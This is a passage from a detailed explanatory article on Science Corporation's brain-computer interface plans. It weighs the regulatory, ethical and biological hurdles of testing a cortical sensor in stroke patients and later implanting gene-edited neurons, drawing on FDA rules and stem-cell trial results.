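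Stroke patients could therefore help the company learn whether surgeons can handle the sensor, whether it works when wet and warm, and how noisy it is on a human brain. They are a poor group for learning whether someone could use it, because the people most likely to want a BCI for movement or speech, such as those with ALS or a spinal cord injury, have much less damage in the cortex and no swelling. Awake patients having surgery for epilepsy or a movement disorder would provide better evidence on decoding, though usually for less than an hour. The outline mentions stroke only as an example, so the company could recruit these patients too.

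### What would count as success?

Without published criteria, almost any recording could be presented as encouraging. A fair test would compare the sensor with a standard electrode strip beside it and use brain scans to check whether the tissue underneath was alive. It would also measure each electrode's electrical impedance, which helps distinguish a broken contact from inactive brain tissue. The table shows how this test could separate real results from uninformative ones.

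| | Success | Failure | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | No more bleeding, infection or tissue damage than in similar patients without the sensor | Injury under the sensor, an infection along its wire, or a delay to urgent surgery | A few patients without problems, or a complication that the stroke could equally explain |
| **Signal quality** | Most electrodes record activity that matches the standard strip, or a clear response to nerve stimulation | The strip records activity from living cortex and the sensor does not | The sensor lies on dead or deeply anaesthetised cortex |
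| **Stability** | Noise and impedance stay steady for days, and signal changes match those on the strip | Electrodes fail or noise rises while the strip stays steady | The surgeon removes the sensor before closing, or the tissue dies during the recording |

Safety will take the most patients to establish. If the true rate of a complication is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

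*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For the ten patients in New Mexico, *p* is about 26%, so even their results do not rule out harm in one patient in four. Thirty patients without a complication would lower the limit to about 10%. A small amount of extra harm from the sensor would also be difficult to notice because death and disability are common after these strokes.

A useful signal could come much sooner. If half of all placements landed on silent tissue, as in New Mexico, there would be a 25% chance of getting no signal from either of the first two patients, but about a 97% chance of recording from active cortex in at least one of the first five. Choosing the site from a scan should improve those odds.

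## Can the test go ahead without FDA approval?

US rules allow the test to go ahead without FDA approval if an institutional review board (IRB) agrees that the sensor is not a "significant risk device" and the FDA does not object. Science Corporation argues that the sensor does not pose a significant risk because it is tiny and the patients will already be having major brain surgery, according to The Next Web. That argument is reasonable for a sensor that Günel removes before closing the scalp, but much weaker for one that he leaves in.

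### What the rule requires

A company usually needs an investigational device exemption (IDE) to test an unapproved device in people. The rules are in Title 21, Part 812 of the federal regulations (eCFR, *Investigational Device Exemptions*).

If the device carries significant risk, the company must apply to the FDA. The application must describe how the company makes the device and report all earlier laboratory, animal and human tests, including unpublished bad results. The study can begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency objects. An institutional review board (IRB) must also approve the study.

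If the device does not carry significant risk, the company needs only the IRB's approval. The study then counts as having an approved IDE, so the FDA's rules still apply. The company must label the device as investigational, make sure patients give informed consent, monitor the study, and keep records. It may not promote the device, charge more than its costs, or claim that the device is safe or effective.

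It must also investigate any unexpected serious harm immediately. If it finds an unreasonable risk, it must stop the study within five working days of that finding and within 15 working days of first hearing about the problem. It would then need approval from the IRB and the FDA to restart.

The rule lists four kinds of significant-risk device: an implant, a device that supports life, a device of substantial importance in diagnosing or treating disease, and any other device that "presents a potential for serious risk". The first three count only if they present that potential too. Writing *I*, *L* and *D* for those three and *R* for the potential for serious risk, the definition is

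significant risk = (*I* and *R*) or (*L* and *R*) or (*D* and *R*) or *R*

which reduces to *R*. So the only question is whether the sensor could seriously harm a patient.

The rule's 30-day mark does not by itself determine whether a sensor carries significant risk. The rule defines an implant as a device that a surgeon places in a cavity of the body and that is "intended to remain there for a period of 30 days or more", but the FDA can also decide to treat devices with shorter stays as implants.

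The regulation does not define "serious". FDA's *Significant Risk and Nonsignificant Risk Medical Device Studies* (2006), its guidance for IRBs and companies, counts harm as serious if it could threaten life, cause permanent damage, or require treatment to prevent permanent damage. An IRB must also consider the risks of any procedure done only for the study. The guidance's examples of significant-risk devices include implanted monitors that measure pressure inside the skull, which surgeons often use in patients with brain swelling.

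### Who decides?

The company makes the first assessment and explains it to the IRB. If the IRB disagrees, the study can't start without the FDA's permission, and the company must report the disagreement to the FDA within five working days. That reporting rule makes it hard for the company to quietly take a rejected plan to a more lenient IRB.

If an IRB agrees with the company that the device poses a nonsignificant risk, the FDA can overrule it by notifying the company that it must apply for approval. But the agency does not routinely review studies of such devices before they start, so it may not learn of a doubtful decision in time. That is less likely here because the plan has been in the news.

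The company could also ask the FDA which class applies before going to an IRB. The agency's answer would be final, and the company would not have to submit a full application to get it.

An IRB can agree that the sensor poses a nonsignificant risk and still reject the study. The Stanford IRB's guide for researchers, *Medical devices*, warns against confusing nonsignificant risk with minimal risk, which is roughly the risk of everyday life or a routine examination. Placing a sensor on someone's brain is unlikely to qualify as minimal risk, so the IRB would still have to decide whether the knowledge gained justified the risk.

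### Which class fits the sensor?

The sensor does not penetrate the brain or stimulate it, and surgeons already place electrode strips on the cortex in other operations. The patient needs the craniectomy anyway, so the study does not add the risks of opening the skull. If Günel removes the sensor before closing, the main added risks are a torn blood vessel, contamination and a slightly longer operation.

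In a craniectomy, Günel could also see much of what he was doing and treat bleeding at once. *High-resolution neural recordings improve the accuracy of speech decoding* describes sliding some electrode arrays under the dura through a small hole that surgeons had already made for another treatment, after checking each patient's scan for large veins in the way. Günel's view would be much wider.

The company's argument is weaker if it relies on how dangerous the patient's operation already is, because the rule is based on whether the device could cause serious harm, not on whether that harm is small compared with the patient's other risks. Suppose 20% of patients have a serious complication after a craniectomy, and the sensor causes one more in every 200 patients. The total would rise only to 20.5%, an increase too small for a small study to detect, but the sensor would still have seriously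 hurt one patient in 200.

Existing safety evidence can't settle the question. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) reviewed penetrating, surface and blood-vessel devices and found small, sometimes overlapping groups of patients and incomplete long-term follow-up. Published complications include neurological problems and wound problems around the time of surgery. Tu advises against treating any of these designs as generally safe.

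The table applies the rule to three ways of running the test. The last column is a judgement, since no IRB has published a decision on the sensor.

| Plan | Implant under the rule? | Main added risks | Likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the sensor before closing the scalp | No | Bleeding, contamination, a few more minutes of surgery | Nonsignificant risk is defensible |
| Leave it in for several days | Only if the FDA decides so | Infection, hidden bleeding, pressure on the cortex, removal | Significant risk |
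| Leave it in until surgeons restore the skull, often months later | Yes, if the planned stay is at least 30 days | The same risks for longer, plus scar tissue around the sensor | Significant risk, almost certainly |

The harm from extra operating time depends partly on when Günel places the sensor. The urgent step in a craniectomy is relieving the pressure, so the patient could lose brain tissue if he delays opening the dura. Adding a few minutes after that should do less harm, though longer operations tend to have higher infection rates. An IRB could set a time limit and require him to skip the sensor if the patient becomes unstable.

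A wire through the skin would add to the infection risk, and an infection near the brain can kill. Even a wireless sensor would be a foreign object in a surgical wound.

How the sensor is removed could alone determine the device's risk class. Doctors can often pull out a thin electrode strip at the bedside, but a pea-sized sensor might need an operation. If the patient had that operation only because of the study, its risks would count as part of the device's risk. Removing the sensor when surgeons restore the skull would avoid an extra operation, but would usually leave it in for more than 30 days.

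### How did similar devices get permission?

In 2021 guidance on implanted BCIs that restore movement or sensation to people with paralysis or amputation, the FDA wrote that it generally considers them significant-risk devices. The guidance covers both surface and penetrating electrodes, so a device that only rests on the cortex can still be significant-risk.

But Science Corporation can argue that the guidance does not cover its first sensor, because the sensor only records and does not restore any function. The guidance is not binding. It advises companies to consult the FDA before studying a device it does not cover, and suggests an early feasibility study under an IDE for devices still in development. Such a study can sometimes begin without animal tests of the finished device, if the company gives a good enough reason.

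Penetrating BCIs meant to stay in place have gone through the FDA. *Explant Analysis of Utah Electrode Arrays Implanted in Human Cortex for Brain-Computer-Interfaces* examined electrodes from two people who had taken part in studies under investigational device exemptions (IDEs). Paradromics also obtained an IDE for its long-term speech trial. These cases do not establish how a surface sensor should be classified, particularly one that stays in place for only a few minutes.

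*Neuromotor prosthetic to treat stroke-related paresis* describes a trial in a stroke patient, also under an IDE. Surgeons placed four penetrating arrays in the participant's cortex and planned to leave them in for at most three months. The participant gave informed consent before medical and surgical screening, so the surgery was planned rather than an emergency.

Researchers have also used experimental electrodes during operations and hospital stays that patients needed anyway. The 13 patients in *Intraoperative microseizure detection using a high-density micro-electrocorticography electrode array* gave consent under the IRBs of New York University and Duke University. Before the study, an outside laboratory tested whether the surface arrays damaged blood cells, were toxic to other cells or contained substances that cause fever.

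An IRB even allowed penetrating arrays in four people with epilepsy at two Harvard-affiliated hospitals, as *Travelling spindles create necessary conditions for spike-timing-dependent plasticity in humans* describes. The patients were having 4 to 21 days of brain monitoring to locate their seizures. Surgeons put the arrays in tissue they expected to remove, and later removed it.

These examples show that IRBs accept some research electrodes in patients having brain surgery. The IRBs may still have considered the risk significant, because both significant-risk and nonsignificant-risk studies need IRB approval.

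Precision's surface film is a better guide. The company first made short recordings in 17 patients at three US centres, during operations in which surgeons routinely map the cortex, according to Neurocritical Care Society's *Brain-Computer Interfaces in Neurocritical Care*. Practical Neurology's *FDA Clears Brain–Computer Interface Device* (2025) reports that 37 people had received the film temporarily by April 2025. The 30-day clearance came through the 510(k) process, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

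After the clearance, surgeons in New York became the first to leave the film in place after an operation, according to Mount Sinai's *Using a Brain-Computer Interface Device for Postoperative Brain Mapping and Testing* (2026). West Virginia University also moved from short recordings to a longer study, as described in WVU Medicine's *WVU Rockefeller Neuroscience Institute, Precision Neuroscience expand partnership*.

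Science Corporation could follow Precision's path by removing the sensor from its first patients before surgeons close the incision, and by involving the FDA before leaving one in. Clearance would also make later research easier, because studies that use a cleared device within its approved instructions are exempt from most of Part 812. Precision's clearance does not extend this exemption to Science Corporation's sensor, which has not been cleared.

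### Can a stroke patient agree to this?

Patients having planned surgery have time to consider whether to take part in research. In *Neuronal tuning and population representations of shape and category*, researchers placed extra electrodes in three people with epilepsy who were already having their skulls opened. They discussed the research with the patients one to two months before surgery and again the day before.

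A patient with a swelling stroke may have only hours. The swelling can make the patient too drowsy to follow a conversation, and a stroke on the left side of the brain often damages language. Someone who struggles to speak may still be able to decide, so doctors must check whether the patient can understand the choice and express a decision. If not, a relative may have to decide about both the operation and the research on the same day.

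Federal rules allow a "legally authorized representative" to consent to research for someone who cannot. State law determines who can be the representative, often a spouse, an adult child or a parent. Some states have clear rules for research, while others mainly address medical treatment. Science Corporation has not named the hospitals that would take part, so it is unclear which state's law would apply.

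The relative's choice is difficult because the sensor offers the patient no expected medical benefit. Federal rules limit the risk to children in studies that don't directly benefit them, but set no equivalent limit for adults who have lost the ability to decide. The IRB must still find the risks reasonable given the knowledge the study could produce, and it must add safeguards for people with impaired decision-making.

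If doctors can't reach a patient's representative in time, the team should leave the sensor out. The FDA allows some emergency research without consent, but a company must apply to the agency for it even when the device carries no significant risk. Science Corporation wants to avoid an FDA application, and this one would probably fail anyway, because the exception requires a prospect of direct benefit to the patient and a sensor that only records can't provide one.

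An IRB should also ask why the first patients need to be people who may be unable to consent. Starting with patients having planned surgery for epilepsy or a movement disorder looks like the better choice, because they could decide for themselves. Stroke patients might allow longer recordings, but leaving the sensor in longer also makes it harder to argue that the device carries no significant risk.

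### Keeping research separate from treatment

People often assume that anything a doctor offers in hospital is meant to help the patient, which researchers call the therapeutic misconception. It is especially likely here, because relatives may have heard that BCIs restore speech and movement. The consent form should state plainly that the sensor will not treat the stroke, restore any ability or contain living neurons.

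The treating doctors should decide on the craniectomy, and the patient or relative should agree to it, before anyone mentions the sensor. Someone outside the surgical team could then explain the research, make clear that refusing will not affect the operation, and ask the relative to describe the study in their own words. A relative who says the sensor will help the patient recover has not understood the explanation.

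If the sensor is still in place when the patient recovers enough to decide, the team should ask for the patient's consent to continue. A patient who says no can stop further recording, although FDA policy generally requires researchers to keep data they have already collected.

### Günel's two jobs

Günel would place the sensor while working for the company that makes it. Hodak says Günel will keep Yale posts that include chairing the board of Yale Medicine, the university's physician practice. The company did not say in its announcement whether it pays him, whether he owns shares, or how Yale will manage the conflict.

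Having both jobs is legal. Under Part 812, a company may use its own employees as investigators, the people who carry out a study. But Günel could influence the test when choosing patients, judging whether it is safe to place the sensor, deciding when to remove it, and interpreting complications. He is also the person discussing the plan with IRBs. Even without a financial interest, he has a professional stake in a good result.

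The company's preferred route would also remove a formal check on investigators' financial interests. Under the full IDE rules, investigators must disclose these interests to the company and update the disclosure until a year after the study ends. The company passes the information to the FDA only when it applies to sell the device. The shorter list of duties for nonsignificant-risk studies does not require investigators to make this disclosure, so any disclosure during the first test would depend mainly on the university and the IRB.

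Universities must review investigators' financial interests in a private company when the US Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health, funds the research. The rule covers payments of more than $5,000 over a year, or any shares in the company. A study funded by Science Corporation might fall outside this rule, but many universities apply similar standards to all research. They can appoint an independent monitor, limit an investigator's role, or require the investigator to disclose the interest to patients or give it up.

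For research on people, the Association of American Medical Colleges recommends a stricter default, under which someone with a significant financial interest should not conduct the study without a compelling reason, such as a skill that few others have. If Günel has such an interest, his skill looks like a weak reason for him to conduct the first test, because many neurosurgeons could lay a small sensor on a cortex that is already exposed. His expertise would be harder to replace in designing the surgery for the biohybrid device.

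Using another surgeon at Yale would solve only part of the problem, because Günel runs the department where Yale's neurosurgeons work. Federal rules stop IRB members from reviewing studies in which they have a conflicting interest, but do not automatically exclude members who work at an investigator's hospital. Yale could use an outside IRB, and the company could ask a surgeon at another hospital to place the first sensors. An independent doctor with the authority to stop the study could judge any complications.

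## What must be solved before neurons go into a patient?

Before Günel can implant a biohybrid device, Science Corporation needs a different kind of neuron from the one it tested in mice. Brown and colleagues took those neurons from embryos of the same inbred strain as the recipients. Mice of one inbred strain are nearly identical genetically, so the immune system mostly accepts such a graft, and the team gave no drugs to protect it. The researchers think this genetic match may be a key reason so many neurons survived, but they write that it "is not an option for translational approaches", meaning treatments for people.

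### Making human neurons

Human neurons for transplants usually come from pluripotent stem cells, which can keep dividing and turn into almost any cell in the body. Embryonic stem cells come from an embryo four or five days after fertilisation, as the review *Clinical trial highlights* explains. Induced pluripotent stem (iPS) cells start as ordinary skin or blood cells, which researchers return to an embryo-like state by switching on a few genes. Technicians add chemical signals to either kind of stem cell in roughly the order an embryo would produce them, and over several weeks the cells turn into young neurons.

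Science Corporation appears to use iPS cells. In the company's 2024 post, Hodak says the cells descend from a donor's fibroblast, a connective-tissue cell, from two years earlier, and that his team had been editing its descendants ever since. He adds that the company can't easily produce the line again because it resulted from a long series of unlikely events. The company can freeze a large stock and thaw one vial at a time, but a harmful mutation in that stock could still undo years of work.

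The company could instead make neurons from each patient's own cells, which would avoid most of the rejection problem. Hodak estimates this would take many months and cost over a million dollars per patient. A shared stock is cheaper, and technicians can test a sample of every batch before anyone receives it.

### Stray cells and tumours

A stem cell that fails to become a neuron can keep dividing after surgery and form a tumour. If a fraction *f* of the cells in a batch are still stem cells, the chance that an implant of *N* cells contains at least one is

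*P* = 1 − e^(−*Nf*)

If there is one stem cell per million cells, an implant of a million neurons has a 63% chance of containing at least one stem cell. For an implant of 200,000 neurons, the chance is 18%. One stray stem cell would rarely start a tumour, but very low contamination is hard to prove. To be 95% confident that it is below one in a million, technicians must test about three million cells and find no stem cells. That is several times as many cells as the implant would hold, and the usual tests destroy the cells.

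The team at Kyoto University Hospital purified cells for a Parkinson's disease trial by sorting them on days 11 to 13 of production (Sawamoto, Doi and colleagues, 2025, *Phase I/II trial of iPS-cell-derived dopaminergic cells for Parkinson’s disease*). They kept only cells that carried CORIN, a surface protein found in the part of the embryo that produces dopamine neurons. The final product was about 60% cells still developing into dopamine neurons and 40% dopamine neurons. The team also put cells from the same donor line into rats and found no tumours after 24 or 32 weeks, when fewer than 1% of the graft's cells were dividing.

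Science Corporation would need a similar way to select cortical neurons, but it might not want a completely pure product. Hodak says the neurons need the right glia, the brain's support cells, and some glia can divide. Gene editing adds another risk, because technicians usually grow a new population from a single cell after each edit. Long periods of growth in a dish favour cells that divide quickly, including some with mutations common in cancer.

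### Stem-cell grafts in Parkinson's disease

The closest human evidence on whether transplanted neurons survive or form tumours comes from trials in Parkinson's disease, which destroys the dopamine neurons that supply the putamen, a structure deep in the brain. *Phase I trial of hES cell-derived dopaminergic neurons for Parkinson's disease* (2025), published in *Nature* alongside the Kyoto results, reports on a US and Canadian trial of a frozen cell product called bemdaneprocel. *Human embryonic stem cell-derived dopaminergic cells for Parkinson's disease* (Paul, Bjartmarz and colleagues, 2026) reports first-year results from Sweden and the UK for STEM-PD, another frozen product.

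In all three trials, surgeons injected young dopamine cells into the putamen on both sides of the brain. Neurologists rated movement on a scale from 0 to 132 (worst) after patients had gone without their usual medication for about 12 hours. The bemdaneprocel figures in the table come from the review *Parkinson's Disease Cell Transplantation Therapy*.

| Trial | Patients | Immune-suppressing drugs | Tumours on scans | Change in movement score |
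|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto | 7 | 15 months | None in 24 months | 9.5 points better on average (6 patients) |
| Bemdaneprocel | 12 | 12 months | None at 18 months | Low dose 8.6 points better, high dose 23.0 better, on average |
| STEM-PD | 8 | 12 months | None in 12 months | Low dose 3 points better, high dose 9 worse (medians) |

The absence of tumours is encouraging but not conclusive. Twenty-six of the 27 patients were alive a year or more after surgery. With no tumours in 26 patients, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 11%, by the same calculation as for the sensor's complications. The Kyoto grafts grew slowly over two years. Sawamoto and colleagues think the cells were spreading out rather than multiplying, because the grafts did not absorb more of a tracer that marks dividing cells.

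The grafted cells did survive. In Kyoto, the putamen's uptake of a substance that dopamine neurons absorb rose by 7% at the low dose and 63.5% at the high dose. High-dose patients received more than five million cells on each side of the brain, so people have already had larger grafts than the million neurons Hodak has in mind.

Benefit is less certain, because none of these trials had a comparison group and everyone knew who had been treated. The average Kyoto patient improved by 9.5 points in the neurologist's examination but by 3.1 points when the team added patients' own reports of daily life, which implies those reports worsened by about six points. In STEM-PD, the high-dose patients scored worse without medication, but they had cut their daily medication by 27.5% and spent less of the day with poorly controlled symptoms.

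Bemdaneprocel has the longest follow-up of the three products. Sarva, Henchcliffe and colleagues (2025) report in *Continued Evaluation of Bemdaneprocel Following a Phase 1 Study for Parkinson’s Disease* that the phase 1 trial met its preset safety criteria at one year. Shapiro (2026) reports in *AAN 2026* that movement benefits have lasted up to three years. According to *The translational journey of human pluripotent stem cells*, bemdaneprocel is now in a phase 3 trial in which some patients have sham surgery. That trial should show whether the cells caused the improvement.

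Japan has moved faster. In 2026 it conditionally approved a treatment developed from the Kyoto work, requiring its maker to collect more evidence. In *The First Stem Cell Therapy for Parkinson's Is Here*, the newsletter writer drglorioso also identifies the Kyoto trial as the therapy's foundation. A Korean group has tested a similar high-purity product in an early trial (Chang, Na and colleagues, 2025, *Phase 1/2a clinical trial of hESC-derived dopamine progenitors in Parkinson’s disease*).

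These results suggest that donor neurons can live in a human brain for years, but they provide much less evidence about whether such neurons could carry detailed signals. A dopamine graft can help by releasing its transmitter near the right cells, whereas a biohybrid neuron must form working synapses and keep its cell body next to one particular light and electrode.

### Should patients take drugs or receive edited cells?

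The immune system recognises foreign cells largely by proteins on their surface called human leukocyte antigens (HLA), which vary from person to person. T cells, a type of white blood cell, attack cells whose HLA proteins differ from the patient's own. The Kyoto team chose a donor with two copies of Japan's most common set of HLA genes, which matches 17% of the Japanese population. Matched and unmatched patients did equally well, but with seven patients the team could have detected only a large difference.

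All three Parkinson's trials also used drugs that weaken the immune system. The Kyoto patients took tacrolimus, and their doctors halved the dose after 12 months and stopped it after 15. Scans then showed no sign of inflammation around the grafts. Sawamoto and colleagues cite fetal dopamine grafts that survived for 9 to 16 years, even though doctors had stopped the drugs within 18 months. A biohybrid patient might therefore need the drugs for only about a year.

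But a year of immunosuppression can be dangerous. Ten weeks after surgery, one STEM-PD participant died of a fungal lung infection that had spread to the brain. The patient was taking tacrolimus, azathioprine and steroids. Paul and colleagues judged the infection probably related to the drugs and unlikely to be related to the cells. One death among 27 patients in the three trials is a rate of 3.7%, but with so few patients, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 19%. That would be a serious risk for someone who wants to control a computer and could have a wired implant without these drugs.

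A biohybrid implant might also provoke more rejection than the Parkinson's grafts did. It would sit next to the meninges, the membranes around the brain, which contain more immune cells than the deep tissue where the dopamine cells went. The hardware could also cause inflammation.

Science Corporation wants to avoid immunosuppressive drugs by editing the cells so that the immune system does not recognise them. Researchers commonly disable two genes that cells need to display their HLA proteins, which leaves T cells with little to recognise. But natural killer cells, another part of the immune system, attack cells with no HLA, so researchers often add a protein such as CD47 that inhibits the attack.

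Early human evidence for this approach comes from outside the brain. In 2025, doctors in Sweden reported transplanting donor insulin-producing cells with these three changes into the forearm muscle of a man with type 1 diabetes. He took no immune-suppressing drugs, and the fully edited cells were still alive and making insulin after 12 weeks. His immune system destroyed the cells that lacked the full set of edits. The method can work in a person, but the evidence covers one patient, a short period and a different kind of cell.

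T cells could attack even a patient's own neurons after the company adds the gene for the light-sensitive protein. The protein comes from algae, and cells normally display fragments of their proteins on HLA. Editing the neurons to remove HLA could also solve this problem, because they would not display those fragments.

The immune system normally removes cells infected with a virus and some that are turning cancerous, but it may miss both in a graft that is hidden from it. A safety switch, an added gene that kills the graft when the patient takes a particular drug, would partly address this risk. The switch would need to work in nearly every cell, including any that had mutated.

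### Can human neurons grow into the cortex?

Few of the mouse graft's axons got far past the pia, the membrane that covers the brain. In a human, axons would have to grow farther to reach the middle layers of the cortex, where much of the sensory input arrives, because the human cortex is two to three times as thick as a mouse's. A surgeon would probably also have to open the arachnoid, a membrane above the pia and separated from it by fluid, so that the implant could touch the brain. To help axons through, the surgeon could make small openings in the pia or weaken it with an enzyme. But many of the cortex's blood vessels run along the pia, so this would cause some of the bleeding that the surface design is supposed to avoid.

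Human neurons are also slow to mature. The mouse neurons were active within three weeks, and training began soon afterwards. Human cortical neurons mature at close to their usual pace even in a mouse's brain, where they can take most of a year to fire and connect like mature cells. A patient might wait months to learn whether the implant works. The company could let the neurons mature for longer in the laboratory, but older neurons have more fibres that can be damaged during handling, and they usually survive transplantation less well. Drugs that speed up maturation in a dish might help, although the company would have to show that they do no harm.

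Adding neurons could also cause seizures. The cells in the mouse study were mainly excitatory, meaning they make other neurons more likely to fire, and the device would activate many of the implanted cells at once with light. Brain surgery itself carries some risk. *The translational journey of human pluripotent stem cells* states that patients given bemdaneprocel had no adverse events related to surgery, but *Parkinson's Disease Cell Transplantation Therapy* lists surgery-related seizures, which stopped with two months of treatment.

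Surgeons have already grafted a different kind of neuron into patients to reduce seizures. They inject NRTX-1001, made by Neurona Therapeutics, into the hippocampus, a deep brain structure where seizures often begin. It contains inhibitory neurons, which make other neurons less likely to fire. *Potential for Therapeutic Alteration of the Underlying Biology of Epilepsy* reports preliminary results in which seizures fell by 82% in five adults with drug-resistant epilepsy. The review *Gene therapy for epilepsy* describes a trial at several hospitals with no comparison group. Seizure counts vary a lot, so some of the fall may have other causes. In 2025 the company was preparing a phase 3 trial with sham surgery.

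Science Corporation might need to include some inhibitory neurons to keep its graft from becoming overactive, but these cells tend to migrate. In mice recovering from seizures, human inhibitory neurons "extensively migrate" and join the brain's circuits, according to *Rewiring the seizing brain*. Epilepsy treatment benefits when cells spread through the damaged area, but in a biohybrid device, a neuron that leaves its compartment loses contact with its electrode.

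### Light-sensitive genes in people

Doctors have already put genes for light-sensitive proteins into people's eyes. In retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease, the cells that detect light die while other retinal neurons survive. Doctors can inject the eye with a virus that carries such a gene, so that some of the surviving neurons respond to light themselves.

In 2021, researchers described a 58-year-old man who had received such a gene from the French company GenSight. He wore goggles that converted a camera image into pulses of amber light. After months of training, he could locate and touch a large notebook in 92% of attempts and a small box of staples in 36%. He could not do the tasks without the goggles.

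The US company Nanoscope has more systematic evidence from a trial that compared its treatment, which needs no goggles, with a sham injection in 27 people with retinitis pigmentosa. Over a year, eyesight improved more in the 18 treated patients than in the sham group. The company began applying for FDA approval in 2025.

These trials show that human neurons can make a light-sensitive protein and pass useful signals to the brain. They do not test gene-carrying cells placed on the cortex. The eye is also a much simpler case, because light reaches the retina through the pupil and the treated neurons already connect to the brain.

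### Oxygen inside the device

Hodak lists low oxygen and sudden changes in blood sugar among the main threats to the grafted neurons. At first, the graft has no blood vessels, so everything the cells need must diffuse in from the brain. For a layer of tissue with oxygen on one side, the greatest depth that oxygen can reach is

*d* = √(2*DC* / *M*)

where *D* measures how quickly oxygen diffuses, *C* is its concentration at the edge, and *M* is the rate at which the cells use it. Typical values for the human cortex are 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ square metres per second for *D*, 0.045 moles per cubic metre for *C* and 0.026 moles per cubic metre per second for *M*. They give a depth of about 0.08 millimetres. If young neurons used only a quarter as much oxygen, the depth would double to 0.16.

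The mouse implant was well within this limit, because its wells were only 0.015 millimetres deep and faced the brain. But if a fin on the planned full device is 2 millimetres wide and its 4,000 neurons sit 0.015 millimetres apart, they need 30 rows, and the last row is about 0.45 millimetres from the brain. Even with the lower oxygen use, only about the first ten rows would get enough oxygen. Those rows hold about 1,300 neurons, a third of the number planned for each fin.

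Science Corporation has not explained how its design would supply the deeper cells. The company could widen the gaps between fins so that fluid circulates, pump in oxygen, or encourage the patient's blood vessels to grow in. New vessels would take days or weeks to grow, and many neurons could die before then.

The openings through which oxygen reaches the neurons and axons grow out also let in salty body fluid, which corrodes electronics. So the company has to seal the circuits completely while leaving the neurons exposed. Hundreds of thousands of electrodes sit at the boundary between the two, and a tiny leak at any one of them could disable much of the chip.

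### Could a surgeon take the implant out?

In the mouse study, when Brown and colleagues removed the implants to examine the tissue, the sheets of wells routinely broke and pulled away large pieces of cortex. The torn tissue contained blood vessels, which the team took as evidence that the implant had become tightly attached to the brain. These implants were not designed to be removed, but the result is still worrying because the biohybrid device needs the fibres that held them in place to work.

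In a person, tearing those vessels could cause a stroke. The loss of neurons could also undo the main argument for the design. Suppose an implant 5 millimetres square pulled away half a millimetre of human cortex. At 30,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, the patient would lose about

5 × 5 × 0.5 × 30,000 = 375,000 neurons

A sheet that size has about 118,000 wells, so the butcher number would be around three. The true figure would be lower because the outermost layer of cortex has few cell bodies, but it would no longer be close to zero.

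Surgeons might need to remove the device because of an infection, a tumour or a broken chip. If the chip breaks, they could instead switch the implant off and leave it in place. Putting the battery and radio in a separate unit would let surgeons replace them without touching the graft. Replacing the electrodes would be much harder, because each one has to line up with a living neuron.

An infection or tumour would leave less choice about removing the implant. A safety switch could kill the grafted neurons first, and their fibres would break down over the following weeks, which might loosen the implant. But blood vessels and scar tissue would remain, and a surgeon can't wait weeks to remove a seriously infected implant. Before a human trial, the company should show in a large animal that a surgeon can remove a mature implant without serious injury.

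A tumour could also be difficult to detect. The Parkinson's teams monitored their grafts with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), but a chip can distort the image where a tumour would start. The company may need materials that cause little distortion, or another way to monitor the cells.

### What would the FDA ask for?

The biohybrid device joins electronics to living cells with added genes, so US law treats it as a combination product. The FDA chooses which of its centres leads the review based on the product's primary mode of action, the part that contributes most to the intended treatment. The centre for biological products leads if that part is the neurons, or the centre for devices if it is the electronics.

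Which FDA centre leads the review may depend on the disease. The neurons clearly provide the treatment in an implant that releases dopamine, but the company could argue that they are part of the sensor in one that reads speech. When the primary action is unclear, the FDA considers which centre has handled similar products or knows most about the main safety questions. Here the main questions are about tumours, rejection and gene editing, so the biologics centre looks more likely. A company can request a formal decision, which the FDA must make within 60 days of accepting the request.

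If the biological centre leads the review, the company would normally file an investigational new drug application (IND). As with the device application, the trial may start after 30 days unless the FDA stops it. But there is no equivalent for INDs of the nonsignificant-risk route that Science Corporation wants to use for the sensor, so an IRB could not let the company put unapproved neurons into a patient without an application to the FDA.

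The FDA would expect most of the safety work to use the same cells that patients will receive. To look for tumours, researchers usually put human cells into mice without a working immune system and monitor the mice for many months. They would also check whether cells had moved elsewhere in the brain or body. The agency would want the electronics tested for heating, electrical safety, leaks and toxic materials. The cells and electronics also need testing together, because heat or light could harm the neurons, and the neurons' surroundings could damage the chip.

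A sheep or pig would be better than a mouse for testing the surgery and a full-size implant. But no animal test can fully predict how a person's immune system will respond to edited human cells. Animals reject human tissue more strongly than people reject other people's tissue, and human CD47 may not work properly on another species' immune cells. The company could test edited pig neurons in a pig, but those would not be the product it plans to sell.

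The company would also have to show that it can manufacture the implant safely. The heat or radiation used to sterilise ordinary implants would kill the neurons, so technicians would have to assemble the device in sterile conditions. A standard test for bacteria takes 14 days, so the company would have to keep the neurons in the device healthy for that long or use a faster test. The FDA recommends following patients who receive gene-edited cells for up to 15 years, so someone would have to pay for that care if the company closes.

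### Is 16 months realistic?

The company is unlikely to meet Hodak's target of about March 2028 unless it is already close to testing its final device in animals. If it files with the FDA in early February 2028, after two months of analysing tissue and writing reports, the animal study would have to end by early December 2027. Nine months is a reasonable minimum to look for tumours and let human neurons mature, so the animals would need surgery by about March 2027. The company would therefore have to settle on its cells, chip and manufacturing method within four months of Hodak's statement to Bloomberg.

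Science Corporation might be further along than its publications suggest. By November 2024 it had spent two years editing its cell line, and it may have started long animal studies since then. But Dina reported in November 2026 that the company was still designing its first human trials. The schedule above leaves no time for a failed batch, an unexpected tumour or an FDA hold.

A smaller first test is more plausible. The company could implant a single layer of neurons and use only a few lights and electrodes. The single layer would largely avoid the oxygen problem. Even then, results would come slowly. In Kyoto, the team implanted cells on one side of the first patient's brain and waited eight months before treating the other. The STEM-PD team took 20 months to enrol eight people, with a safety review before each operation.

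The first disease treated will affect how much risk is acceptable. Someone with a fatal disease and no good treatment might reasonably accept an implant that surgeons can't safely remove, but a person with paralysis who could use a wired BCI has much less reason to. Hodak had chosen the first disease but not named it when Inside BCI reported his target.

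## What do the company's eye implant and funding say about its prospects?

PRIMA, Science Corporation's first product, is the best evidence of what the company can do with an implant in people, though it contains no living cells. It treats geographic atrophy, a late stage of age-related macular degeneration. The light-detecting cells at the centre of the retina die, so people can no longer read or recognise faces but keep their side vision. A surgeon slides a 2-millimetre-wide square chip under the dead area in an operation that takes two to two and a half hours.

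### How the chip works

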